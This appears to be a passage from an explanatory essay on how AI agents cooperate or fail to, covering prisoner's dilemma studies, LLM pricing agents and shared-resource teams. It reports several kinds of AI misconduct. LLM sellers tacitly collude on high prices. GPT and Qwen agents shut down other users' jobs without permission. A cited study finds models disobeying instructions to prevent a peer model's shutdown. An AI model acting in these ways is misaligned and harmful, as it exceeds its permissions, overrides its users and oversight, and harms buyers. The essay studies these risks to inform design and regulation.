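An agent may be able to cooperate without reading the other agent's code if it knows how similar the two are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives an example using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player submits only a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the measured difference between the two agents is no larger than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

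If both players choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect occasionally. The gap is now 0.1, so A's agent cooperates 80 percent of the time. But B's agent also measures a larger difference and cooperates only 90 percent of the time. A's expected payoff falls to 2.9, so A loses by cheating. The measurement has to respond to the cheating itself. A score based on the two agents' writing style, for example, would not change when A lowered its threshold.

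More controversially, an agent may reason that a similar agent will probably make the same choice it does. Critics object that its choice doesn't cause the other's, so it should defect regardless. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns the agent's reasoning into a formula. Suppose that if an agent switches from cooperating to defecting, the other makes the same switch with probability b. The expected payoff from switching is then bp + (1 − b)t, so cooperation holds if b is at least (t − r)/(t − p). This is the same ratio as before, and with the payoffs in the first table it is again one half.

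Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without information about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then gave each model a score for its similarity to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and asked for a decision ten times at each score. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent, seven times out of ten, and never at 90 or 100.

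The models relied too much on the score. Gemini and Claude cooperated more even when it came from comparing random coin tosses, so a dishonest agent could claim a high similarity and collect t when the other cooperated. Similarity worked much less well in a public-goods game, in which several players can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. By the formula, a b above one half should be enough there too. In groups, the models' behaviour therefore differed from what the theory predicts.

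The same experiments give the best available evidence on whether a model treats its own copies differently from a rival's model. Kundu and colleagues measured how similar five models were on tests of moral judgment, personality and decision-making. The scores ranged from 62 to 99 percent, often high enough for models from different companies to cooperate. When the models played each other using scores from the moral or personality tests, they earned about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. They earned almost none of it when the scores came from a very hard exam, on which their answers differed widely. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether it was the same model. A model may therefore treat a rival's model like a copy of itself if the two seem to reason alike.

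### Repeated games between language models

In the AI race game, language models' choices changed a great deal with their instructions. Their choices also depend on which developer built them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The models knew which round was the last, and reasoning backwards from it implies that they should never have cooperated.

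| Model | Cooperation overall | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 3% | under 3% |

Opus cooperated often, doing so 93 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated but less than 5 percent of the time after a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated while the other player could still retaliate, then always defected in the last round.

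Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 percent. The gaps between models are less certain than these figures suggest, because the largest models faced only fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing, while the smaller ones also played each other. GPT-5 Nano is also very small, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time.

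A high cooperation rate doesn't show that a model takes reciprocity into account. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 percent when their partners kept changing. The small open models mostly didn't follow this pattern. Qwen cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 percent) than with a fixed one (28 percent). An agent that cooperates this way with changing partners gives its user's money to people who will never return it.

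### Agents that keep prices high

When competing sellers' agents cooperate, buyers may be worse off. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces research on this problem to 1999 studies of automated pricing in online shops. The best-known experiment, by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, used simple learning programs that tried out prices and repeated the profitable ones. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish a seller that cut its price, and then to return to the high price. In a 2024 study of real markets, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

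Language models don't need a long period of trial and error to coordinate on higher prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level. The markup was 36 percent with three agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Pairing a language model with one of the older learning programs kept prices close to competitive, because the learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to coordinate.

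Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, asked what happens when sellers use language models from different companies. Four agents set prices for 200 rounds and were told to maximise long-run profit. They could not communicate and were not told how demand worked. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four developers and ran each market 20 times. A unit cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column shows profits on a scale from 0 percent (competitive) to 100 percent (monopoly).

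| The four sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Share of the monopoly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 44% | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 13% | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | 97% | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 56% | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 6% | 2% |

The GPT agents earned little because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably protect customers. The market with two Gemini and two Claude agents was the most collusive, while the one with all four models was close to competitive.

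An agent that raises its price helps its competitors, and in Lee's markets the competitors gained more from this than the agent did. Gemini's prices were the highest both at the start and after they settled, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. Gemini's user had not chosen to give up profit to help these rivals.

After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut with a price cut of their own only about one time in five, so grim trigger does not explain these high prices. A seller could therefore have profited by undercutting them. Stronger models might learn to do this, but they might also learn to punish undercutting, which would make the high prices last.

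Under Lee's demand formula, if all four sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, they gain about 0.48 per round between them and their customers lose about 0.66. In the sellers' payoff table, this is the cooperative outcome. Antitrust law is hard to apply here because the agents never made an agreement. Telling agents not to collude may not help. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, cited by Lee, a prohibition in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

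### When separate agents do worse than a shared one

Agents can also fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit everyone involved. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users' requests competed for something scarce, such as a computing budget, a place in a queue of software changes or an appointment at a full clinic. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result when the separate agents could message each other.

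| What the users shared | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue of software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

When the agents sharing the computing budget could not send messages, their results fell to 7 percent for Opus 5 and 2 percent for Sonnet 5. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, a shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

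Every agent in a team used the same model, but this similarity did not solve the problem. Many agents did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per trial. Opus 5 agents never did this. Trials with such interference usually scored higher, though the users whose jobs were shut down might not have considered the results better.

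Similarity can even cause problems when agents need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread out their requests to complete eight jobs. Groups using Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered the average to 5.1, while giving each a different number raised it to 7.25. With different numbers, otherwise identical agents had a reason to make different choices.

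Paliskara and colleagues found remedies that each worked only in certain settings. Adding an agent to lead the team and rank jobs by value helped with the computing budget. Clear instructions about booking urgent patients raised the clinic team's success with Opus 5 from 71 to 95 percent, above the shared agent's 84 percent. For the personal assistants, the best simple fix was to block a purchase until the agent making it had read its messages.

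A shared agent has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. Customers of rival companies may not want to give one agent all their private information. A shared agent is also a good idea only if it serves everyone its decisions affect. For example, a single agent setting prices for Lee's four sellers would have a strong incentive to charge 2.05, which the buyers would have to pay.

### Cooperation in view of the users

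Designers should want agents to cooperate when cooperation benefits the people each agent works for and those people can see the terms. Suppose two rival companies rent time on the same computers, and their agents swap time slots when one has an urgent job. Both companies gain, and both can read the rule and the record of swaps. The agents could write the rule as a short program that stops giving up slots if the other side stops, so neither company would have to rely on the other's goodwill.

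Users need to see the terms on which their agents cooperate, because an agent may cooperate for reasons of its own. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study, found that models sometimes disobey instructions in order to keep another model from being shut down. An agent that favours other agents over its user is not cooperating in the way the user asked, even if its behaviour looks cooperative in a payoff table.

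The users' approval is not enough when other people bear the cost. Lee's sellers, for example, would have been very pleased with their agents. Competition authorities therefore also need access to the instructions and decision records of agents that set prices or bid in auctions, and designers should test whether groups of these agents produce high prices before selling them.

Designers can also control how much agents learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, cooperation in their simulations rose as programs learned more about their opponents. More openness helps when two agents are negotiating a contract that both their users want kept. It is harmful when agents are meant to compete on price or check each other's work, so those agents should learn as little about each other as the job allows. Agents that rely on similarity when deciding whether to cooperate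 should first check how it was measured.

The behavior a designer chooses for an agent may change with the next model release. Affonso's results suggest that a company's purchasing agent could cooperate with suppliers this year and defect after an update, even if the company's instructions stay the same. Developers already publish each new model's scores on mathematics and coding, and they could also publish how it treats other agents.
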